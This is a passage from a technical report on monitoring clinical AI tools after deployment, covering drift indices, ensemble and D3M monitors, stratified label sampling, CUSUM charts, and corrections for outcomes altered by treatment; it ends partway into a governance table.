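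The index depends heavily on sample size. Even if nothing has changed, it averages roughly (number of groups − 1) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in the two periods. With ten groups and 100 patients in each period, the average is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. A small clinic would see a "small change" in a typical month by chance alone, and a "substantial" one in nearly one month in five. With 10,000 patients in each period, the average is 0.0018, so a large hospital could have a real and persistent change while the index stays well below 0.1.

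Even with a suitable limit, the index doesn't measure harm, because its formula doesn't include the model or the patients' outcomes. The result is 0.27 whether the missing value is the most important input or one that barely affects the score. In the example of the ward that lost all its lactate results, the hospital-wide index is only about 0.03, although the patients on that ward may be in danger.

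Testing every input separately also produces false alarms. If a hospital tested each of BEACON's 900 or so calculated values every month, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per test, it would get about nine false alarms a month. If it tested only the clinical variables behind those values (at most 43), it would get about one every two months.

### Four systems followed for up to two years

Kopanitsa's study of four systems at one large healthcare organization provides the most detailed evidence on which of these signals accompany a loss of accuracy. The systems were a model that predicts deterioration on the wards, the sepsis model described earlier, a diagnostic aid for specialty clinics, and a model that predicts bad outcomes from CT and MR scans. Kopanitsa followed each for 18 to 24 months and excluded systems that the organization had retrained or given new thresholds, so deliberate changes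 to the models can't explain the results.

For each month, the study calculated the calibration slope, the AUROC and several signals that don't require outcomes. It then used regression to estimate how the calibration slope varied with each signal. A coefficient of −0.42 means that when the signal was one standard deviation higher, the slope was on average 0.42 standard deviations lower. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

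| Indicator | Deterioration | Sepsis | Diagnosis | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data delay | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08* | −0.23 |
| Change in available inputs | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome is | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07* | −0.08* |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* |
| Clinicians' responses to alerts | −0.07* | −0.06* | Not available | Not available |

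Only missing inputs and changes in available inputs had a clear association in all four systems. In the deterioration and sepsis models, missingness increased most for recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff had not yet completed. Demographics, which a hospital might check first, had no clear association in any system. The rate at which clinicians acknowledged or overrode alerts had no clear association in the two systems that recorded it. This is consistent with clinicians' responses depending on much more than whether the alert is right.

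Kopanitsa also repeated the pooled analysis four times, leaving out a different system each time. The signals about data and workflow explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in the calibration slope, compared with 5% to 7% for the signals about patients. But missing or late data still left much of the variation unexplained, so a hospital can't use these signals to calculate how inaccurate a model has become.

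In three of the systems, calibration worsened before the AUROC fell much. The deterioration model's calibration slope went from 1.01 before it went live to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 afterwards, while its AUROC went from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78. The scan model's AUROC fell sooner, from 0.86 to 0.83 in the first six months and later to 0.79, the largest decline of any system. Its calibration slope fell only to 0.95 and then 0.89, so a hospital that monitored only calibration would have underestimated the problem.

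The signals about missing and late data changed before calibration or at the same time. Kopanitsa tested the order by relating each month's accuracy to the signals from one and two months earlier, and reports that the order held whichever system was left out. Kopanitsa doesn't state how many weeks of warning a hospital would have had. But even a signal that changes in the same month as accuracy is useful if confirmed diagnoses take another two to eight weeks, as they did for the diagnostic aid.

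The study is observational, so it can't show that missing inputs caused the loss of calibration. Each system provided at most 24 monthly data points, which is few for separating six indicators that may change together. The systems are anonymous, so nobody outside the organization can check whether a particular software change explains the results. Kopanitsa warns against treating the effect sizes as universal or using them to set alarm limits.

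All four systems got worse, so the study can't show how often these signals would raise a false alarm when a system stays accurate despite changed inputs. This is perhaps the most important limitation for a hospital choosing an alarm.

### Repeated answers to the same question

A language model that answers the same question differently each time must be wrong at least some of the time. Hospitals can therefore check a model without outcomes or a reference period by having software submit the same question several times and count how many pairs of answers agree.

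San Diego's sepsis reporting system generates seven answers to each question, which form 21 pairs. Agreement is the percentage of pairs that match. If all seven answers match, agreement is 100%. If one differs from the other six, 15 pairs match, and agreement is 71%. A four-to-three split gives 43%.

Noori and colleagues found average agreement of 95.4% overall, with unanimous answers for 83.6% of patient-question combinations. Agreement on the remaining 16.4% must therefore have averaged about 72%, which is close to what one dissenting answer in seven would produce.

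| Question | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the patient pregnant? | 100% |
| Did the patient refuse treatment? | 98.9% |
| Where did the patient go after leaving the hospital? | 98.9% |
| Is the patient in a clinical trial? | 98.8% |
| Does the note show that the patient had already left? | 90.0% |
| Did the patient have severe sepsis? | 88.4% |
| Did the patient have an infection? | 86.4% |

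The model was most consistent when the answer was written in the record and less consistent when it had to interpret a doctor's notes. For example, a patient's destination after leaving the hospital is usually an explicit entry, but a note that a patient "left for imaging" could be mistaken for a discharge.

A hospital could use these figures to decide which answers a person should review, starting with those on infection and severe sepsis. It could also track agreement on each question over time. A fall from 98.9% to 92% on a question about treatment refusal would be suspicious, even though 88% is normal for severe sepsis. Such a fall would be easy to miss in the overall average, which covers 17 questions.

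High agreement doesn't prove the answers are right. If the software retrieves another patient's note, the model may give the same wrong answer seven times. An update could also increase agreement while reducing accuracy, for example by making the model always answer "no" when a note is unclear.

### Confidence scores

Models that classify images usually produce a probability for each possible finding, and the highest probability can serve as a confidence score. For example, a model might give "no tumour" a probability of 0.98. If wrong answers tended to have lower scores, a hospital could send low-scoring images to a radiologist and accept the model's answers for the rest. Wrong answers with high scores would then be the dangerous ones, because no radiologist would review them.

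*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) compares several confidence scores on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. To evaluate a score, it removes images one by one, starting with those given the lowest confidence, and calculates the error rate among those that remain. The average of these error rates measures silent failure, and lower is better.

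Suppose a model misreads 50 of 1,000 scans, and a radiologist takes over the 100 with the lowest confidence. If those 100 include 40 of the errors, 10 errors remain among the other 900 scans, a rate of 1.1%. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the 100 scans include only about 5 errors, and the error rate among the rest is still 5%. The measure repeats this calculation for every number of removed scans, so it depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence score identifies errors.

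Researchers have developed more elaborate scores, some of which require running the model many times with random parts switched off or training a separate component to predict errors. But *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of the advanced methods it tested was consistently better than the model's ordinary probability across medical datasets. In a broader comparison of image classifiers, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that the ordinary probability performed best overall.

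More complicated methods didn't reliably improve on the ordinary probability, but that probability may still not be good enough to protect patients. These studies are several years old and concern image classifiers, so they can't show how well newer models, or language models, estimate their own reliability.

### A panel of models for brain bleeds

Many commercial products don't reveal a confidence score or how the model works. A hospital can still give the same scan to other models and check whether they agree. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, which they call the Ensembled Monitoring Model, on products that detect bleeding inside the skull on CT scans.

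The team at Stanford trained five models of different designs to detect bleeds, using 18,370 CT studies from a public competition. Each new scan goes to the commercial product and to all five models, and the software counts how many of the five agree with the product. If four do, agreement is 80%. The method doesn't need the correct diagnosis for a new scan or access to the product's internal workings, but the team did need labelled scans to train the five models.

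They tested it on 2,919 CT studies from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The main test was of a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The product was about four times as likely to be wrong when at least one model disagreed with it. But all five models agreed with it in 138 of its 592 errors. The study's totals imply that 117 of these were missed bleeds, where the panel would have confirmed a false "no bleed". Most of the 138 scans showed very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. Fang and colleagues are particularly concerned about these cases because complete agreement could give a radiologist false confidence.

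Rechecking every scan on which one model disagrees would be impractical, since that would be 45% of this sample. The team therefore flagged scans where the product reported a bleed if no more than two of the five models agreed, and scans where it reported no bleed only if all five disagreed. They then estimated the benefit for different proportions of scans with bleeds, assuming that a radiologist who rechecks a flagged scan always gets it right.

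| Scans with a bleed | Product reports a bleed: gain in accuracy | False alarms | Product reports no bleed: gain in accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gains are measured against the product's accuracy without the panel. When bleeds are rare, many of the product's positive reports are wrong, so a second opinion helps a lot. Its negative reports are then nearly always right, and most of the flags on them waste the radiologist's time. A hospital therefore can't assume that limits chosen for an inpatient ward will suit an outpatient clinic. The reported gains may also be too high, because the team chose the limits by looking at the product's accuracy at each level of agreement, apparently on the same scans it used to measure the gains.

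In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief about the method, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that its performance also differed by gender, age and race. They note that uncertainty is only one thing to monitor, because poor images or faulty input data can also make a model fail.

The change in agreement over months is probably more useful for detecting a gradual decline than agreement on a single scan. All five models agreed with the product on 55% of the test scans. If that figure fell to 45% after the hospital bought a new scanner, somebody should find out why. The 2025 paper proposes this use but doesn't test it. The method would fail if the product and the five models all made the same errors on the new scanner's images, which is a real possibility when they all learned the same task from similar images.

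### Plausible versions of one model

Training a model produces one set of internal settings, although many slightly different sets would fit the training data almost equally well. Models with these different settings mostly make the same predictions for patients like those in the training data, but their predictions are more likely to differ for unfamiliar patients. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use these differences in a method called D3M.

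1. **Train.** The developers train the model so that its last layer describes a range of plausible settings instead of one. The average across that range gives the prediction that clinicians see.
2. **Calibrate.** The software draws a random group of past patients that the model wasn't trained on, for example 50. It samples many plausible versions of the model and counts how often each one's predictions differ from the main prediction. It keeps the highest count, then repeats the process with many other random groups to learn which counts are normal.
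3. **Deploy.** The software does the same for 50 new patients and raises an alarm if the highest count is unusually large.

Let d(k) be the share of patients for whom version k disagrees with the main prediction, and let φ be the largest d(k). The alarm goes off if φ for the new patients is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the values from the second step. With α = 10%, only about one in ten groups of past patients would reach that threshold. Suppose that in 90% of those groups, the most divergent version disagreed on fewer than 8 of 50 patients. If the most divergent version disagrees on 11 of the next 50, the hospital gets an alarm.

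Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on data where they knew the model had become less accurate. On microscope images of lymph nodes from a hospital that prepared its slides differently, D3M detected the decline in 89% of tests with 10 images and 99% of tests with 50. It was much less reliable on heart disease data from different hospitals, detecting the decline in 38% of tests with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. The heart disease results also varied widely when the team repeated the experiment. With 50 heart patients, a simpler method that trains a classifier to tell old data from new detected the change in 98% of tests.

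D3M doesn't need the original training data after the model goes live, which helps when those data are confidential patient records. But a hospital can't add it to a closed commercial product, because the developer has to build it into the model. An α of 10% also means frequent false alarms, about five a year if the hospital checks a new group of patients every week and nothing changes.

### Failures that leave no trace in the data

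Suppose a model uses a patient's age, temperature and blood results to estimate the risk that a standard antibiotic will fail. In March, treatment fails in 100 of 1,000 patients, as the model predicts. Resistant bacteria then spread through the region, and by September treatment fails in 250 of 1,000. The resistant bacteria cause the same fever and blood results as the earlier bacteria, so assume that the model's inputs are exactly the same for the September patients as for the March patients.

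The model is a fixed formula, so it also produces the same 1,000 scores and still predicts 100 treatment failures, although there are now 250. The share of missing inputs and the alert rate are unchanged, and the stability index is zero for every input. A panel of other models trained on the older data would give the same answers as in March. D3M's plausible versions would disagree about the same patients, apart from random variation. No statistic calculated only from inputs and scores could detect the change, because those numbers are the same in both months.

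This is pure concept shift, and real cases are usually less extreme. Patients whose treatment fails come back, and doctors may order more cultures or prescribe a different drug, so some inputs may eventually change too. The hospital's laboratory might also report more resistant bacteria before anyone has counted the treatment failures. But those reports are outside the model's inputs and outputs, and somebody has to know that resistance affects the model's accuracy.

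### Large changes that do no harm

A model can also remain as accurate as before after a large change in its inputs. Suppose a hospital opens a clinic for older people, and the share of its patients over 75 rises from 20% to 45%. The stability index for age would be about 0.30, well above the customary limit. But if the model was trained on many patients over 75 and predicts their risks as well as it predicts those of younger patients, this change would trigger an alarm even though the model's accuracy had not fallen.

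Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on general internal medicine hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. The data changed over time, but the model's performance hardly fell. D3M correctly raised few alarms, while the comparison methods raised more.

In another test on the same records, they trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added older ones to the test group. This time performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, because the model had never learned from such patients. All the methods detected the change, but a hospital could not have told from the size of the shift alone whether it was harmful.

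## Checking accuracy against confirmed outcomes

Changes in a model's inputs don't reliably show whether it has become less accurate, because a large change can be harmless and accuracy can fall while the inputs stay the same. To check accuracy, a hospital has to establish which patients had the disease and compare those diagnoses with the model's recommendations. This requires enough reliable labels and a way to account for treatment that changed the outcome.

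### Which patients to review

A review has to include patients the tool didn't flag, or the hospital won't learn about missed cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British paper, discusses tools that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually check quality by comparing one reader's report with another's, which they can't do if no radiologist has read the image. The paper suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal. According to the paper, adverse-event reports are too rare to rely on.

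A purely random sample wastes most of the reviewers' time when the disease is rare. In the earlier example, a tool flags 500 of 10,000 patients, and 200 patients have the disease. A random sample of 725 would include only about 15 patients with the disease. The hospital could instead review half of the flagged patients and one in twenty of the others, which is also 725 patients, and weight each patient's result by 1 divided by the probability of being selected.

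| | Patients | Reviewed | With the disease | Weight | Estimated total with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 250 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 475 | 4 | 20 | 80 |

Without weights, the tool appears to have found 60 of 64 cases, a sensitivity of 94%. Weighting gives the correct sensitivity of 60%, or 120 of 200 cases. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI, weights its physicians' reviews in the same way.

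Samples chosen by diagnosis need a similar correction. If a vendor tests this tool on 100 patients with the disease and 100 without it, the tool will flag about 60 of the first group and 4 of the second. Its positive predictive value is 94% in this sample but 24% among the hospital's patients. Yousef and colleagues warn that predictive values from such enriched test sets may not apply to routine practice.

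Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the estimate of 80 missed patients is based on four cases in the sample. The true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 205, so the sensitivity could be between 37% and 85%.

The hospital can reduce this uncertainty by reviewing more of the patients whose scores were just below the threshold. Suppose 1,000 unflagged patients have such scores and include 60 of the 80 missed cases. If reviewers examine 175 of them and 300 of the other 8,500, the total is still 475, but the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases falls from about 39 to 28. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, shows that dividing cases into groups and sampling the more informative ones more often within each group can give more precise estimates than either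 technique alone. The paper comes from Amazon and isn't about medicine, but it addresses the same problem of rare errors and few labels.

Reviews should include patients with very low scores. When a clinic's blood results stop arriving and the software substitutes normal values, the patients it misses may have some of the lowest scores in the hospital. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples more often where its models are uncertain, but the proof requires every patient to have some chance of selection. If a model is confident but wrong, this method will select few of its errors for review, so the minimum chance shouldn't be tiny.

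Their method also uses the predictions for patients nobody reviews. Suppose a model's scores imply that 150 of 10,000 patients have a disease. Reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen patients and find 20 cases, but the scores implied only 15. The model underestimated by 5 cases per 1,000 patients, so the hospital adds 50 to the model's 150 and estimates 200 cases. A poor model doesn't bias this estimate, because the reviews measure its error, but it makes the estimate less precise. Brawand and colleagues extend the idea to several models of different cost and accuracy. On simulated data and three healthcare tasks, their confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those of a similar method with one model, at budgets where the choice of model mattered.

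### Who decides what the patient had

Yousef and colleagues list three ways to establish the truth in pathology: agreement among several experts, additional laboratory tests, and the patient's later outcome. Expert review is the quickest to arrange for most tools, but reviewers make mistakes, and even a small error rate matters a lot when nearly everyone is healthy.

Suppose reviewers recognize every real case but wrongly diagnose 1% of healthy patients. Among the 9,420 healthy patients the tool didn't flag, that would produce about 94 false cases, more than the 80 real ones. The estimated sensitivity would fall from 60% to about 42% even though the tool hadn't changed. A second expert should therefore check every case that reviewers find among unflagged patients, which adds little work because there are few of them.

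Reviewers also shouldn't see the tool's recommendation, which could influence their judgement. Whether they should see what happened to the patient later depends on the question. If the hospital wants to know whether a patient had cancer in January, a biopsy in June is excellent evidence. If it wants to know whether the tumour was visible on January's scan, the radiologist shouldn't see the biopsy report, because someone who has read it will probably find a suspicious shadow. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a similar problem with job advertisements. A reader who knows that a job pays well may be more likely to classify it as remote, and the audit will then show a link between pay and remote work that the reader created.

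Checking a tool against later diagnoses costs less than expert review because doctors make those diagnoses anyway. A hospital can look up everyone its tool scored a year ago and count the unflagged patients who have since received the diagnosis. The count will be too low because some patients never return, but a rise is still informative if patients return and doctors test them about as often as before.

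### How many cases it takes

Suppose a tool's sensitivity is known to be 80%, and the hospital wants to notice if it falls to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power). The number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately

n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ is the new one. The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% power. With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.7, the result is 109 cases, and the hospital would raise an alarm if the tool had found 80 or fewer of them.

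At ten confirmed cases a month, detecting this fall takes about 11 months. A subgroup with a fifth of the cases has two a month, so detecting the same fall within that group would take four and a half years.

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Confirmed cases needed | At ten a month | At two a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 70% | 109 | 11 months | 4.5 years |
| 75% | 419 | 3.5 years | 17 years |

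These times don't include the wait for the last diagnosis. They also assume that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate that from a sample too, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 231 cases from before the fall and as many from after it. Collecting the later cases would take nearly two years.

The cases also have to be independent of one another. BEACON, the intensive care model in Bern, made more than 1,000 predictions per patient, but 1,000 predictions for one patient are much less informative than one prediction for each of 1,000 patients. Noori and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole patients instead of single predictions.

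A hospital that looks at one month at a time has little chance of noticing that a tool's sensitivity has fallen to 70%. With ten cases a month, it could treat a result as a warning only if the tool found five or fewer, because even a tool that hadn't deteriorated would find six or fewer too often by chance. At 70% sensitivity, the tool would find five or fewer in only about 15% of months.

### The cumulative sum chart

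A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations across months, so a run of slightly bad months can trigger an alarm even if no single month would. Factories have used these charts since the 1950s. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* notes that they are better suited to detecting small, gradual changes than methods that compare one time window with another.

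1. **Choose a reference value.** With ten cases a month and a sensitivity of 80%, the tool should miss two a month.
2. **Choose an allowance.** This is often half the change the hospital wants to detect. At a sensitivity of 70% the tool would miss three cases a month, so the allowance is 0.5.
3. **Add up the deviations.** Each month, subtract 2.5 from the number of missed cases and add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that a good year can't hide a later decline.
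4. **Raise an alarm at a limit.** Here the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 4.

| Month | Missed cases | Missed cases − 2.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. With a limit of 4, the chart gives a false alarm about once every six and a half years on average if the tool's sensitivity stays at 80%, and takes about eight months to detect a fall to 70%. With a limit of 2, it detects the fall in just over four months but gives a false alarm about every 19 months. The right choice depends on how the hospital responds to an alarm. If staff spend a few hours checking data feeds, the lower limit is probably better, but if the hospital switches the tool off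 at every alarm, a false alarm every 19 months may be too frequent.

A CUSUM can also follow a tool's outputs without labels. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes charts for chest X-ray products that track whether each product reports a finding more or less often than expected, adjusted for the patient's age and sex. These charts are quick because they don't require diagnoses, but they can't show whether the findings are correct. The researchers had no chart results to report for one site because they extracted its data after the platform's 30-day retention period had ended.

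### An alarm about women in Bern

Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM to check whether BEACON's accuracy was diverging between men and women. For each 18-day period, they calculated the AUROC for each sex and took the difference. They estimated the normal size and variation of this gap from the first two periods, then set the allowance at half a standard deviation and the limit at four standard deviations (0.225).

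In early February 2026, the gap for circulatory failure reached 0.311 and the running total reached 0.231, just over the limit, which set off an alarm. The total then fell. A lasting change would have kept it high, so Noori and colleagues concluded that the alarm probably came from the small number of patients in some periods.

Their explanation is plausible. The pilot included only 64 women over about six periods, or roughly 11 per period, and not all of them developed circulatory failure. The measure also subtracts the lower AUROC from the higher one, so chance alone would produce a gap above zero in nearly every period, even if BEACON were equally accurate for both sexes.

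The limit is very uncertain because its standard deviation is estimated from only two values. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from less than half the estimate to more than thirty times the estimate. The chart's false-alarm rate is therefore unknown. A longer baseline would help, but the hospital would have no working chart while collecting it.

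Over the whole pilot, BEACON's AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. A CUSUM chart compares this gap with its own baseline, so it can't detect a gap that was there from the start. A lack of alarms therefore wouldn't have shown that BEACON was fair, and the hospital has to compare the groups directly.

Checking many subgroups also produces more false alarms. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The hospital can reduce that chance to about 5% by lowering the rate for each test to 0.5%, but it then needs 201 cases per group instead of 109 to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. At two cases a month, collecting them takes more than eight years. It is therefore better to choose in advance a few groups with a specific reason for concern, such as patients from the clinic with the new scanner.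 Davis and colleagues suggest that small organizations could pool their data through regional health information exchanges. Pooling provides more cases but can hide a fault that affects only one hospital.

### Separate tests for data and accuracy

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals use one statistical test to detect a change in the data and another to detect a loss of accuracy.

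The data test checks whether the patients before and after deployment could have come from the same distribution. It needs no labels when checking only for a change in inputs. The accuracy test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ. Its null hypothesis is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ is the old performance and M₁ the new. If τ is 5 percentage points, a hospital with thousands of cases won't get an alarm about a real but trivial fall of one point. A variant compares current performance with a fixed minimum, such as a sensitivity of 75%.

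If the data test finds a change, the hospital runs the accuracy test, and if accuracy has fallen, it looks for the patients most affected. This order saves labels because the hospital uses them only when something has changed. But it is safe only if the data test includes outcomes. A test of inputs alone would miss the antibiotic resistance in the earlier example, so the hospital would never run the accuracy test. Dolin and colleagues include a test for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, but it needs labels from both periods, so this order saves few labels in the most dangerous case. I would also run the accuracy test on a fixed schedule.

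A test that finds no loss of accuracy is evidence that the tool is fine only if the test had enough cases to detect a loss. Dolin and colleagues don't cover language models.

### Outcomes that treatment has changed

All of these calculations assume that the outcome reveals whether the recommendation was right, but it doesn't when staff act on a prediction and prevent the event. Davis and colleagues give an example from Vanderbilt, where a model called LACE+ predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They divided the number of patients who returned by the number the model predicted. The ratio showed no clear trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall in the last year of the study. A fall could mean that the hospital had become better at preventing returns or that the model had become less accurate, and the ratio can't show which.

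*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) suggests following only the patients who received standard care, because no extra treatment altered their outcomes. Doctors tend to give extra treatment to patients with high scores, so the remaining group is biased. The method therefore compares patients with the same score over time, and it works if one of two conditions holds.

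The stricter condition is that treated and untreated patients with the same score would have had the same risk without treatment. It fails if doctors notice something the score doesn't reflect, such as a patient looking grey, and treat the patient because of it.

The weaker condition allows for such judgement as long as its effect stays constant. Suppose patients with a score of 20% have a 20% risk without treatment. Doctors treat the sickest, so only 15% of the untreated patients have the event. If the untreated rate later rises to 22% and doctors choose as before, the risk without treatment for everyone with that score has risen by the same 7 points, to 27%. But if doctors have become better at spotting the sickest patients, the untreated rate could stay at 15% while the overall risk rises to 27%, and the hospital would miss the change.

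Doctors' trust in the tool can also delay detection. If they treat nearly everyone with a high score, few untreated patients remain at the scores that matter most. Feng and colleagues found this effect in simulations.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues compared several other corrections on simulated data about readmissions. In one, the hospital decides at random which flagged patients get a follow-up appointment. If 80% of them get one, each of the 20% without one counts five times, just as in the weighted sample. This requires few assumptions, but the hospital has to withhold appointments from some patients it believes to be at risk. Alternatively, it can estimate from past records how likely each patient was to get an appointment and weight patients by that estimate. It then has to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome. The third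 approach checks whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group of patients, without using such weights.

| Method | What the hospital needs | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Follow only patients with standard care | Their scores and outcomes | Doctors' choices don't depend on risks the model misses, or the resulting bias stays constant |
| Randomize treatment and weight | A trial during normal care | Every patient has a known chance of each treatment |
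| Estimate treatment chances and weight | A preliminary study of how doctors respond to the tool | Every patient has some chance of each treatment, and the records contain all the shared causes |
| Check for extreme predictions | Scores, treatments and outcomes | The records contain all the shared causes |

The uncorrected method was the fastest to detect a decline when accuracy fell for all patients, partly because treatment had already lowered the observed positive predictive value, but it was among the slowest in some other situations. Of the corrected methods, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the best at detecting a decline. However, it is harder to explain to a hospital board than a positive predictive value, and an alarm may mean only that the model was poorly calibrated for a small group from the start. Randomizing helped only in some situations. The data were simulated,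 so the ranking could be different in a real hospital.

### Reviewing free text

A draft note or an answer has no single outcome to compare it with, so clinicians have to grade it. They agree more easily on specific questions than on whether an answer is good. Using a grading list, or rubric, they might check whether an answer about chest pain recommends emergency care, gets every dose right, and takes the patient's allergies into account. Two clinicians can grade the same answer separately, and a third can settle any disagreements. Physicians often disagree about errors, as they did in Korom and colleagues' study, so a hospital should measure how often its graders agree before it relies on their grades.

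Clinicians can't grade thousands of answers a month, but a language model can apply the same rubric to all of them. Hospitals still need clinicians to measure how often the model is wrong. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* has physicians review a sample and uses the model's labels to adjust the estimates.

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers and calls 1,000 of them unsafe. Physicians who don't know the judge's verdicts then review 200 of those 1,000 answers and 200 of the other 9,000.

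| Judge's verdict | Answers | Reviewed | Unsafe according to physicians | Estimated unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 |
| Safe | 9,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 180 |

The best estimate is 780 unsafe answers, or 7.8%, instead of the judge's 10%. The 95% interval is roughly 6.0% to 9.6%. If the physicians had reviewed 400 answers at random and ignored the judge, the interval would have been wider, at about 5.2% to 10.4%. The judge's labels therefore make the physicians' reviews more informative but don't replace them.

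A high rate of agreement can be misleading here. This judge agrees with the physicians on about 94% of answers, which sounds excellent, but a judge that called every answer safe would agree on 92%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is about 0.64 for this judge and 0 for the one that calls everything safe. But kappa doesn't show that this judge misses 180 of the 780 unsafe answers, or 23%. Hospitals should therefore ask a vendor for the share of unsafe answers its judge catches as well as for its agreement with clinicians. They should also ask which clinicians, task and model version the figures refer to. A judge that is good at checking citations may be worse at judging whether advice is safe.

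### Why retraining can make things worse

Yousef and colleagues consider retraining the model on recent data an option only after somebody has investigated why its accuracy fell. If the cause is a broken input, retraining can hide the fault.

Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have an abnormal blood result, and 155 of those have the disease. Of the 9,000 patients with normal results, 45 have the disease, a risk of 0.5%. Then one of the hospital's three equal-sized clinics stops sending results, and the software substitutes normal values. The model now receives normal values for about 333 patients with abnormal results, including about 52 with the disease.

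A model retrained on these data assigns a risk of about 1% to patients with a normal result. Its predictions add up to the right number of cases again, so a chart of overall calibration no longer shows a problem. But the 333 patients still have a risk of 15.5% and get a score of 1%, while patients whose results really are normal get a score twice as high as it should be. When somebody repairs the connection, the retrained model will be wrong for everyone with a normal result.

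Retraining can also remove the signal that made a tool useful. In the earlier readmission example, 30 of 100 flagged patients would have returned to hospital, and appointments prevented ten of these returns. A model retrained on the outcomes assigns such patients a 20% risk. If the hospital books appointments only for patients above 25%, it stops booking them for this group, and 30 return. Davis and colleagues call this "updating away useful signals". They add that retraining is prone to overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of a small sample, and may be no better than recalibrating the old model's scores.

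Sometimes an alarm goes off when nothing is wrong. If the team in Bern had retrained BEACON after the alarm about women, they would probably have been responding to chance variation. Dolin and colleagues warn that models that update continuously can fit such fluctuations and silently lose accuracy.

Retraining works when the patients or their care have really changed and the new data are sound. In a 2022 study, Feng and colleagues tested a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Their monitoring chart raised an alarm for a fixed model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. They warn against using the same patients' outcomes both to update a model and to monitor it. A retrained model's sensitivity is also unknown at first, so at ten confirmed cases a month the hospital may need most of another year to find out whether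 retraining helped.

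## Who watches deployed systems and what they do when a signal fires

An alarm protects patients only if somebody receives it, has time to investigate, and is allowed to restrict the tool. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's framework, in which a monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review the figures, who has to act if they change, and what that person should do.

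The framework covers system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity means the software runs without errors and hasn't been disrupted by changes to other hospital software. Performance means the tool stays accurate as patients and practice change. Impact means the tool still benefits clinicians and patients. Even an accurate tool may not help if it only flags patients the doctors had already noticed.

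The table shows what such plans might look like for the risk tool used at three clinics in earlier examples and for a tool that drafts notes. The entries are invented and are not Stanford's limits.

| Tool and principle | Measure | Limit for action | Who acts | First action |
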